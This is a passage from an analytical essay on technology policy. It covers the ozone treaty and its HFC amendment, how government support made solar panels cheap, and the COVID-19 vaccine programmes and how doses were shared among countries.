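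The economist Eugenie Dugoua, in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2025), argues that the treaty itself increased research on substitutes. She compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. An earlier version of her paper found that, after governments signed the protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. According to a summary of the research, almost all the science and innovation on substitutes followed the treaty and lowered costs enough for governments to agree to further cuts. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, also reject the sceptical view, after comparing expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation.

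Dugoua's comparison makes it unlikely that a general boom in chemical research explains the increase. It less clearly separates the treaty's effect from that of other events in the same years, because the ozone hole had just alarmed the public and American firms expected new rules at home anyway. Patent counts are also a better measure of research effort than of how useful the resulting inventions were.

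DuPont's history suggests that both sides are partly right. Its chemists worked on substitutes in the late 1970s, but the company largely stopped around 1980 because it saw no market for chemicals that cost several times as much as CFCs. So the industry knew of promising molecules before 1987, which made a treaty easier to imagine, but it had little reason to turn them into products until governments restricted CFCs. A ban in one country would have given it less reason to do so than a worldwide schedule of restrictions.

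### Replacing the replacements

Most of the new chemicals were also harmful. Industry first turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage ozone. But HFCs can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 their use was growing by 10% to 15% a year, mainly because the treaty was removing the older chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Governments had steered companies away from chemicals that damage ozone without ruling out replacements that warm the climate. The switch was still an improvement, since CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too.

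At a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, members agreed to add HFCs to the treaty. Rich countries began cutting in 2019 and must reach an 85% reduction by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut by 80%, and a smaller group that includes India and the Gulf states has until 2047 to cut by 85%. Companies again had substitutes to sell. Honeywell and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, had developed refrigerants with little warming effect and supported the amendment.

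By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, though a single year of decline is weak evidence of a trend.

Money has become harder to raise. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that the fund needed $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion, the trade publication Refindustry reported during the talks.

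### Results

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. In the stratosphere over Antarctica, the level of these substances has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The fall is slow because some CFCs last a century or more.

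Recovery of the ozone itself is harder to detect because weather changes the size of the hole from year to year. In 2026 an unusually strong ring of polar winds produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA reports that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, compared satellite measurements with simulations by month and altitude, and found the pattern of recovery expected from falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals.

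In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme project that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The treaty also substantially limits global warming, though this was not its original purpose. Its first measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, and the Kigali Amendment will avert another 0.3°C to 0.5°C by 2100, according to estimates cited by IISD, a Canadian research institute.

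### Illegal CFC-11 and other leaks

CFC-11 was once widely used to make insulating foam, and every country was supposed to have stopped producing it for such uses by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that since 2012 its concentration in the air had been falling about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although governments were reporting almost no production. The gas was building up more in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, and other measurements pointed to emissions from eastern Asia.

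Two groups then narrowed the search. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues analysed air from monitoring stations on one South Korean and one Japanese island. They traced the air to its origin with weather models and found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase. No station was close enough to other suspected areas to locate the rest.

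China's government inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted producers. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had also dropped sharply. But the violation had lasted for years, and scientists could trace it largely because two stations happened to be downwind.

The members have not fixed that weakness. In November 2026 they failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they also faced a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and the amounts scientists observe in the air, and responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

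Some of the remaining emissions are legal. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are slowing the recovery. According to *Repair delayed* (2026), the Indian magazine Down To Earth's report on new research, these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade. In November 2025, the treaty's members postponed a decision on these raw materials, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

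### Why CFCs were an easier case than most

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Negotiators could therefore limit production at a few factories instead of policing millions of refrigerators. The same companies also had the skills to make the substitutes, so a ban threatened one of their products more than their survival, whereas coal companies could not switch as easily to a replacement for coal.

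The costs were modest too, even lower than the EPA had forecast. The harm was easy to picture, and much of it would fall on the citizens of the countries best able to act. No government lost military or economic power over its rivals by changing its refrigerants, so the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes hardly applied. CFCs also last long enough to spread through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can check a country's reports without entering its territory.

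Climate policy shows how much these conditions mattered. The United States led the effort on ozone but rejected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, while Britain resisted ozone controls but championed controls on greenhouse gases. Sunstein attributes the reversal largely to domestic costs and benefits, since influential estimates suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every party complied. Barrett advised dividing the climate problem into separate agreements for individual gases. The Kigali Amendment came close to that, and in a January 2024 Project Syndicate article he and his co-authors called for more narrow, binding agreements on the Montreal model.

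## Solar power: national industrial policy with a worldwide benefit

Several governments paid for solar technology one after another, without a treaty and mostly for their own reasons. Solar panels became cheap, and buyers all over the world now benefit. A solar cell turns light directly into electricity, and manufacturers join cells into panels, also called modules. In 1957, electricity from the first commercial cells cost about $300,000 per megawatt-hour. By 2019, solar electricity cost about $20 per megawatt-hour, according to Bistline's review of *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*.

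Nemet (2019) credits the fall in the cost of solar power to the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China, in that order. Greg Nemet, who teaches public policy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, interviewed 75 people in 18 countries for the book.

### What each government wanted

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, made the first practical silicon cell in 1954. Coal and oil were so cheap that satellites were almost the only market for the cells, according to MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy. The US government was racing the Soviet Union into space and would pay almost any price for a power source that lasted. On Vanguard 1, launched in 1958, the battery-powered transmitter stopped after about three months, while the solar-powered one ran for six years.

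The oil crisis of 1973 gave governments a second reason to support solar power. The US government wanted to depend less on imported oil, so it funded research and bought panels in batches. Its interest faded in the 1980s under President Reagan, as oil became cheap again.

Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, kept developing solar power. Its electronics companies also found customers who would buy solar cells without a subsidy. Sharp put tiny cells in calculators and larger ones on offshore oil platforms, as e-mc2.gr's *What Drove Solar PV Price Reductions?* recounts. In 1994 the government began the world's first major subsidy for rooftop panels, a rebate that shrank on a fixed schedule.

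Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens wanted to close nuclear power stations, cut emissions and build an export industry. A 2000 law required grid companies to buy solar electricity for 20 years at a fixed price, initially about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, and to pass the cost on to consumers. This arrangement, known as a feed-in tariff, quadrupled the market for panels. German engineering firms also developed machines that automated panel production.

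Chinese officials at first treated solar mainly as a way to bring electricity to poor, remote villages. Then Chinese companies noticed how much they could earn by exporting panels to Germany, and later to Spain and Italy, according to Scientific American's *Why China Is Dominating the Solar Industry*. Almost all of these companies' founders had trained in Australia. One of them, Shi Zhengrong, started Suntech in 2001 with backing from the city of Wuxi. Local governments wanted jobs and export income, and they competed to attract factories with tax credits and cheap land. When European subsidies shrank and Western governments imposed tariffs, Beijing guaranteed high prices for solar electricity at home, partly to rescue its manufacturers. China has been the largest solar market since 2013.

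In the earlier ten-state example, no state would pay 3 for a project that brought each state a benefit of 1. Germany paid for a similar project, solar power, because it expected to keep more of the benefit than it did. Q-Cells, a German company that had been the world's largest solar cell maker in 2008, filed for insolvency in 2012 after Chinese competitors undercut it.

National motives also made the support unreliable. Nemet thinks solar's development took "way too long" for it to serve as a model for other technologies, and *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago*, an article in Science Business, attributes the delay to missed opportunities to scale up. In the mid-1980s the world made only about 20 megawatts of panels a year. At $10 a watt, a government could have doubled demand for about $200 million a year, but few saw a reason to while oil was cheap.

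### The learning curve

Those early purchases mattered because of the learning curve, a pattern in which a product's cost falls by a roughly constant share each time the total amount ever made doubles. If the share is r, the cost after n doublings is the starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 20%, the cost of a panel falls from 100 to 80 after one doubling and to about 33 after five, when total production has reached 32 times its starting level. The early doublings are cheap to buy, since going from 1 megawatt to 2 takes only one more megawatt, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes another thousand.

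Actual prices have fallen at least this steeply. Panels cost 25 euros per watt in 1980 and less than half a euro in 2014, and *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016) puts the rate at about 20% per doubling of cumulative production. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) gives a rate of more than 25% for the period from the early 1990s to 2022, when the price fell from about $10 to $0.25 per watt. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts, because a fortyfold fall takes about 13 doublings at 25% but between 16 and 17 at 20%, which requires about 13 times as much cumulative production.

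Since 2017 the price has dropped by another 75% while the use of solar has grown about fourfold, Nemet said in Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*. At 20% per doubling, fourfold growth would have cut the price by only 36%. Better factories probably explain part of the gap, and a glut of panels explains some of the rest, because companies selling at a loss make prices fall faster than costs. In July 2026 some Chinese panels sold for less than 0.70 yuan per watt, or about 10 US cents, according to Kim (2026) in South Korea's *Electronic Times*.

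Few people expected solar power to become this cheap. In 2010 the Swiss electricity company Axpo estimated that it would cost at least 30 Swiss centimes per kilowatt-hour in 2030. According to Nemet, prices in 2019 were already below the most optimistic expert forecasts for 2030.

The curve does not prove that production lowers costs, because cheaper panels also sell better and research continues in the meantime. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) warns that the standard curve credits deployment with the effects of several causes, and that many technologies don't follow such a curve. Nuclear power, for example, shows little or no learning. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) attributes solar's steep curve to its simplicity. Factories make millions of nearly identical panels, so engineers have far more chances to correct mistakes than they do with a few large reactors.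 A government that subsidises early production of the wrong kind of technology may therefore pay for decades and get very little in return.

### Why clean technology can stay behind

A learning curve describes how a technology improves once people make it, but somebody must first choose to work on it. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) modelled this choice. In their model, companies make goods from a clean input, such as solar electricity, and a dirty one, such as electricity from coal. Scientists improve the machines in one sector or the other and go wherever they expect more profit. The ratio of expected profits is

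clean profit / dirty profit = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

Here η is a scientist's chance of success, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers who produce it, and A is the existing level of technology. The subscripts c and d stand for clean and dirty, and α measures the weight of machines in production. Scientists choose clean research when the ratio exceeds 1.

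The last term favours the more advanced sector, because researchers build on earlier work. The price term favours the backward sector, whose product is scarcer and so more expensive. The number of workers represents market size, which is larger in the advanced sector if customers can easily switch between the two inputs. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, ε, the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the whole expression is roughly (Ac/Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1)). If ε is greater than 1, research goes to whichever sector is already ahead, and its lead grows.

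Suppose that α is 1/3, ε is 3, and clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. The exponent is then 4/3, and clean research earns 0.5^(4/3), or about 40%, of what dirty research earns. A subsidy that raises the profits from clean research by about 150% would draw scientists to it. If clean technology then improved by 3% a year while dirty technology did not improve, it would catch up in about 23 years. The subsidy could shrink as the gap closed and then end, because scientists would by then prefer clean research without it.

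In this model, if the government waits ten years while dirty technology improves by 3% a year, the gap between clean and dirty technology grows from 2-fold to 2.7-fold. Closing it then takes about 33 years instead of 23, so clean technology catches up 20 years later, including the ten-year wait.

A temporary subsidy can prevent disaster only if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in this example, and the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, clean research still takes over, but the growing economy uses more and more of the dirty input, so the policy has to be permanent. If ε is below 1, the economy needs both inputs together, and only an end to growth prevents disaster.

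Acemoglu and colleagues think clean and dirty energy are close substitutes if people can store and transport renewable energy efficiently. That condition matters for solar power because panels can replace coal well at noon but not at midnight. The case for a temporary policy therefore depends partly on cheap batteries and long power lines. In 2025 Germany stopped paying owners of new solar installations for electricity they supply when wholesale prices are below zero, which often happens on sunny afternoons.

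In the model, the best policy combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research because there are two separate market failures. Polluters ignore the damage they do now, and inventors ignore how their discoveries will help later researchers. A carbon tax alone could redirect research, but it would usually have to be higher and would cut present consumption more than necessary.

In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues (2009) added a second country and found that regulation in the North alone may avert a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. Germany's experience fits this result fairly well, since poorer countries now install panels that German consumers helped make cheap. But Germany mostly bought panels rather than research, and the model does not include learning from production.

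### Evidence from car patents

Carmakers offer a better test of the model because each one chooses between clean and dirty research. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty inventions.

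Few countries taxed carbon, so the study used fuel prices, which differ between countries mainly because of taxes. It gave each company its own fuel price, an average weighted towards the countries where the company had patented before 1986. A rise in French fuel tax counts for more at a company that sells mainly in France. Companies with a 10% higher fuel price had about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones.

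Companies also tended to patent more of the kind of technology they had patented before. A company with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents later filed 5.6% more dirty patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. A 10% larger stock of clean patents was associated with 3% more clean patents and no clear change in dirty ones. A company also filed 2.7% more clean patents when other companies had a 10% larger stock of clean patents in the countries where its inventors worked.

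Aghion and colleagues then used these estimates to simulate future innovation. With fuel prices at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40% increase in fuel prices would bring the date forward to 2020. When they removed the influence of past patents from the simulation, the same increase had much less effect, so path dependence can help a policy once research has started to shift toward clean technology.

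The effect on clean patents is less certain than the headline figure suggests. When the researchers grouped hybrids with fuel-saving combustion engines, the estimated effect fell by a third and was no longer statistically significant. In a check on a shorter period, two of three statistical methods showed no reliable increase in clean patents, although both showed a fall in dirty ones. Public research spending on clean transport had no significant effect either, which does not support the subsidy half of the policy derived from the model. The broader finding, that innovation responds to energy prices, has held up better. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022) find ample evidence for it in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a review of later work, though each also co-wrote some of the main studies.

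### Who bore the costs

German households paid for much of the early learning that made solar panels cheaper. The surcharge for renewable electricity peaked in 2017 at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €240 a year before tax for a home that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Tenants paid it while homeowners with suitable roofs collected a guaranteed price for their solar power, and many energy-intensive factories were largely exempt. But the surcharge also funded wind and biogas, and new solar contracts became far cheaper as panel prices fell. The government removed the surcharge from bills in 2022 and now funds the support through general taxation.

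In China the losses fall on manufacturers and on the banks and local governments that back them. *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that more than 90% of major Chinese solar manufacturers were making net losses. Beijing has tried to end the price war with new standards on energy use and cost accounting, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). Large producers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most cells, also tried to set minimum prices in October, but *China solar module prices steady as proposed price floors meet skepticism* (2026) found little movement in export prices.

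This glut is effectively a gift to buyers abroad. Solar's share of the world's electricity rose from 1–2% to 7–8% between the two editions of Nemet's book, and solar power is now spreading faster in developing countries than in rich ones. But the benefit may not last, and the glut makes it very hard for other countries to start their own factories.

The most serious objection concerns forced labour. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University reported in 2021 that Xinjiang, in western China, produced about 45% of the world's solar-grade polysilicon, and that polysilicon manufacturers there had links to programmes that place Uyghurs and other minorities in jobs they cannot freely refuse. The Chinese government denies this and says the programmes are voluntary and help the poor. Independent investigators cannot work freely in Xinjiang, so outsiders rely heavily on company documents and state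 media.

Since 2022, US law has presumed that any product with content from Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Manufacturers can make polysilicon elsewhere, so the world can have both solar power and workers' rights. But a company can send panels free of Xinjiang content to the US and the rest to countries that don't check.

### Whether government missions usually fail

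Supporters of industrial policy often cite solar power as proof that governments can direct innovation. The economist Mariana Mazzucato of University College London has argued for "missions", in which a government sets an ambitious goal, such as landing on the moon, and organises research and business around it.

Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024) argue in *Seven Reasons Why Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies Seldom Work in Practice* that such efforts usually disappoint. They say that officials rarely know enough to choose well and have careers to protect, and that established companies lobby for the money, with some becoming better at winning subsidies than at making products. Their examples include Brazil's attempt to create a shipbuilding industry and Sweden's spending on ethanol from wood. They also cite a review of 49 missions by Batbaatar and colleagues. Researchers had judged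 a third of these successful, but without examining the actual costs or comparing them with other uses of the money.

This last point is the strongest, but it applies to both sides, because without the costs nobody can show that the other two-thirds were a waste. A success rate of one in three might be good if the successes were large enough. The detailed case studies in the book behind the article are all of failures, so they show how missions go wrong but not how often.

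Mazzucato has rejected the claim about self-interested officials, saying it lacks evidence. *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2023), by Henrekson and his co-authors, reports that when critics published an earlier book in 2022, she said it attacked a straw man, and her colleague Rainer Kattel called it "intellectually embarrassing". Neither remark addresses the question about costs.

The history of solar power supports neither side completely. The OECD defines a mission as a coordinated package of measures with a clear objective and a deadline, but nobody coordinated the five countries in Nemet's history. Companies competed to make better panels, and Germany paid for solar electricity regardless of who had made the equipment. That resembles the decentralised trial and error that Henrekson and colleagues prefer. But Germany initially paid more than five times as much for solar electricity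 as for wind, so its government did pick a technology. In 2000, spending the same money on wind turbines or insulation would have cut emissions much more. The choice makes sense only if one counts the later fall in panel prices, which mostly benefited other countries.

### Trade barriers and the spread of solar power

About 85% of solar production now takes place in China, according to Nemet. He did not expect such concentration and doubts that it will last, since countries that rely on solar power will want more control over their supply. Dependence on panels, however, is less serious than dependence on oil or gas. A country that loses its supplier can't build new solar farms for a while, but the panels it already has will keep working for decades.

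The United States first imposed tariffs on Chinese cells in 2012, and the European Union set minimum prices in 2013. The EU dropped them in 2018, partly because installers wanted cheap panels. It has since set a goal for European factories to meet 40% of its yearly clean technology needs by 2030. India reserves some projects for locally made panels. A US law of July 2025 is ending tax credits worth 25% to 30% of the cost of a solar project. Nemet worries most about how abruptly the credits end.

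In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 12 technologies for making polysilicon, wafers and cells, and on some of the machines that use them, according to SMM's *US Extends Tariff Exclusions, China Eyes Export Curbs*. Three weeks later the United States, which wants to build its own cell factories, extended an exemption that lets American companies import 14 kinds of Chinese solar manufacturing equipment without a 25% tariff. Twenty years ago German firms sold such machines to China, and China's rise as a manufacturer would have been much slower if Germany had refused.

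Tariffs slow the spread of solar power less than their size might suggest. If panels cost 10 cents per watt and the whole solar farm costs $1 per watt, a tariff that doubles the price of panels raises the total by only 10%. Losing a 30% tax credit hurts a project much more, and the decision to end the credit came mainly from domestic politics. Slow permits and local opposition also do more harm than tariffs, and Nemet considers them the main obstacles in the United States.

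Demand is also weakening in China, where the government ended guaranteed prices for new projects in 2025. Module deliveries there are forecast to fall in 2026 (Touriño Jacobo, *Module shipments to China expected to fall in 2026*, 2026). Outside China, weak demand prevented a broad price recovery in the third quarter, according to SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026).

Rivalry between states probably sped up the development of solar power, first through the space race and later through competition for export markets. But this happened while scientists, machines and panels could cross borders fairly freely, and Nemet thinks earlier studies of solar costs missed these flows of knowledge. Export controls threaten these flows more directly than tariffs do, and the damage would show up slowly, as fewer countries improved the technology. Unlike building up weapons, installing more solar panels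 does not make a country's neighbours less safe, so governments still have a good reason to keep solar trade open.

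## COVID-19 vaccines: fast development and national hoarding

Governments of rich countries paid for COVID-19 vaccines mainly to protect their own citizens, much as national interests had driven support for solar power. Other countries benefited in both cases. But a year's delay matters more for vaccines than for solar panels, because most people may have caught the disease by then.

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), an article from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. American regulators authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, 11 months later. Some researchers use the term differential technological development for speeding up protective technologies, such as this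 vaccine, and delaying dangerous ones.

### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, under its health and defence departments. It wanted 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

The programme supported six vaccines of three types. Two used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. Two delivered similar instructions inside a disabled cold virus, and two contained the viral protein itself. American regulators had never licensed a vaccine of the first two types, but developers could adapt both types quickly. Protein vaccines had long been used against diseases such as hepatitis B.

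If each of six vaccines has an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%. Vaccines of the same type can fail for the same reason, so it helped to fund different types. Pfizer and Moderna had authorised vaccines by December 2020, while the vaccine from Sanofi and GSK reached the European market only at the end of 2022.

Companies normally wait for trial results before they pay for large-scale production. Under Warp Speed they started manufacturing during the trials, and the government accepted much of the risk that they would have to throw the doses away. Army engineers oversaw factory construction, and officials sped up visas for foreign technicians.

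The government also ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised them. Like Germany's guaranteed price for solar electricity, an advance purchase creates a customer for a product that doesn't exist yet. The company still loses its investment if the vaccine fails, so this arrangement suits large firms better than small ones. Moderna, which had never sold a product, also received money for development.

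It is hard to know how much time the programme saved. Moderna began testing its vaccine in people in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began, and drew on years of publicly funded research into mRNA and related coronaviruses. GAO found that the companies mostly followed the traditional steps but overlapped them, for example by running animal studies alongside human trials. The programme probably helped manufacturing more than invention, but it still missed its production target. Companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, partly because supplies that used to arrive within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks.

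### Why companies build too little capacity

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) argue in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that more production capacity speeds up vaccine supply in a pandemic, and that this speed is worth far more to society than to a vaccine company.

Suppose 5 billion people need a vaccine and factories can make 3 billion courses a year. Vaccinating everyone takes 20 months, and the average person waits 10. With capacity for 4 billion courses a year, it takes 15 months and the average wait is 7.5. If the pandemic initially costs the world $500 billion a month, and the cost falls in proportion to the number of unvaccinated people, the shorter wait saves 2.5 × $500 billion = $1.25 trillion, or $1,250 for each course of added yearly capacity. But manufacturers sell 5 billion courses either way, so the added capacity brings them no extra revenue unless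 buyers pay more for early delivery.

The $500 billion is the researchers' estimate of the monthly loss of world output in early 2021. In slides for a talk that March, also titled *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), they valued additional capacity at $600 to $1,000 per course. In actual deals, a course cost $4 to $60, so even the lowest valuation was ten times the highest price. A company that charged $1,000 during a pandemic would have faced public outrage, and most of the world could not have paid. Governments therefore had good reason to pay for capacity directly.

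Alex Tabarrok, one of the paper's authors, gave a much larger figure in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021). He valued 3 billion courses of capacity at $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 per course. This average includes the first doses, which protect the most vulnerable people, so it is the wrong figure for deciding whether to build another factory. The group was also partly judging its own advice, since it had advised governments to spend more than they did. But the estimated value is so far above the price that the case for more capacity would hold even if the estimate were badly wrong.

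### Who got the doses

By mid-November 2020, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses. Rich countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved just over half of them, according to a count by Anthony So and Joshua Woo in the medical journal *BMJ*.

The World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, created COVAX to buy doses for many countries together. It planned to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Like Warp Speed, COVAX invested in manufacturing before trial results, but it had to raise the money from donors. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* (Eccleston-Turner and Upton, 2021) reports that COVAX needed $6.4 billion for manufacturing by the end of 2020 and did not get it in time. COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022.

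Export restrictions made the shortage worse. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and when infections soared in India in the spring of 2021, the government halted most exports for months. The European Union required companies to ask permission before exporting vaccines, and Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The United States gave priority ratings to 18 supply contracts, which obliged suppliers to serve the American vaccine programme first. The head of the Serum Institute complained that American policy was cutting off his raw materials.

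On 18 January 2021, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that richer countries had administered 39 million vaccine doses, while one of the poorest countries had administered 25 doses. By 8 December that year, people in high-income countries had received about 14 times as many first and second doses per person as people in low-income countries. The figures below exclude China and are taken or derived from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022).

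| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated | First and second doses per person | Deaths averted | Deaths averted per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 1.43 | 8.0 million | 66 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 1.10 | 4.2 million | 37 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 0.75 | 7.4 million | 22 |
| Low | 3.6% | 0.10 | 0.18 million | 2.7 |

The gap narrowed slowly. In June 2022 only 13% of people in low-income countries had completed a first course. Hoarding was one cause, but some manufacturers also broke their contracts with COVAX, some doses arrived close to their expiry date, and many people did not want a vaccine.

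### How many lives wider access would have saved

Watson and colleagues modelled the spread of the virus in 185 countries. They adjusted each country's transmission rate over time until the model reproduced that country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. They then ran the model again without vaccines. The comparison suggests that vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths in their first year, or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

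This estimate is less certain than its 95% credible interval of 19.1 to 20.4 million suggests. When the researchers used officially reported COVID-19 deaths instead of excess deaths, the estimate fell to 14.4 million. Many poor countries do not register every death, so some of the excess death figures are themselves estimates. The researchers also assumed that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines, although many governments would probably have kept restrictions longer.

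COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in the poorer countries it served by the end of 2021, and WHO wanted 40% in every country. Watson and colleagues estimate that reaching the 20% target would have averted another 156,900 deaths (147,800 to 165,400) and reaching the 40% target another 599,300 (577,700 to 622,400). The second figure is only 3% of the deaths that vaccines averted worldwide, but in low-income countries, reaching the 40% target would have more than doubled the deaths averted, from about 180,000 to 380,000. These estimates probably understate the value of early deliveries, because the model multiplies each country's vaccinations by a constant factor and doesn't move the start of vaccination any earlier.

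That study adds doses without taking them from anyone. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) keeps the supply fixed and divides it differently among 152 countries. If all countries had pooled their doses from the start of 2021 and shared them according to each country's number of unvaccinated people, 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of the year. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and risen by 22% in high-income ones.

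The results are much better if rich countries keep their restrictions for longer to make up for having fewer doses, with deaths worldwide falling from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people. But much of this gain depends on an assumption in the model that new variants make the virus more contagious as total infections rise. The Delta variant, for example, does not appear until about 35% of people have had the disease. Moore and colleagues inferred this relationship from a single pandemic, and they call the effect on behaviour highly speculative. They also assume that poor countries could have delivered the doses and that people would have accepted them.

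Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole (2023) conclude in *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access* that sharing vaccines would not have ended the pandemic without more capacity. In their model, stopping it within about a year would have required vaccinating 60% more people under the actual distribution, but only 32% more if countries had shared doses in proportion to population.

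### Whether governments were right to put their citizens first

Governments have a special duty to protect the people who elect them and pay their taxes. American and European money also paid for factories that later supplied other countries. In June 2021, for instance, the United States promised to buy 500 million Pfizer doses for poorer countries. Governments might have paid for less capacity if they had expected to give away most of the early doses.

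The death estimates partly support this defence. Watson and colleagues estimate that every 10,000 doses averted 46 deaths in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones. Rich countries had older populations and better vaccines, but they also relaxed restrictions sooner, which makes their vaccines look more effective in the model. A government that gave up doses in January 2021 would have put many of its own elderly citizens at risk.

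But we can learn little from these averages about the later doses, which were given to healthy young adults and then as boosters. Moore and colleagues tested a compromise in which each country vaccinates everyone over 65 and then shares its supply. Sharing at that point achieved much more than waiting until everyone over 40 was vaccinated, because by then many poor countries had already had large waves of infection. In 2021, a group led by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a similar limit, under which a government may keep doses until COVID-19 is about as dangerous to its residents as seasonal flu, and should then share the rest.

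Governments also had reason to pay for vaccines without a guarantee of first access. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the full harm of the pandemic at about $800 billion a month for the United States alone. At that rate, Warp Speed's $13 billion was worth spending if it ended the pandemic half a day sooner, so the country could have shared many doses and still gained far more than it spent. National priority can even discourage production. Moore and colleagues point out that the countries that financed and made the vaccines had little incentive to expand output once they had enough for themselves.

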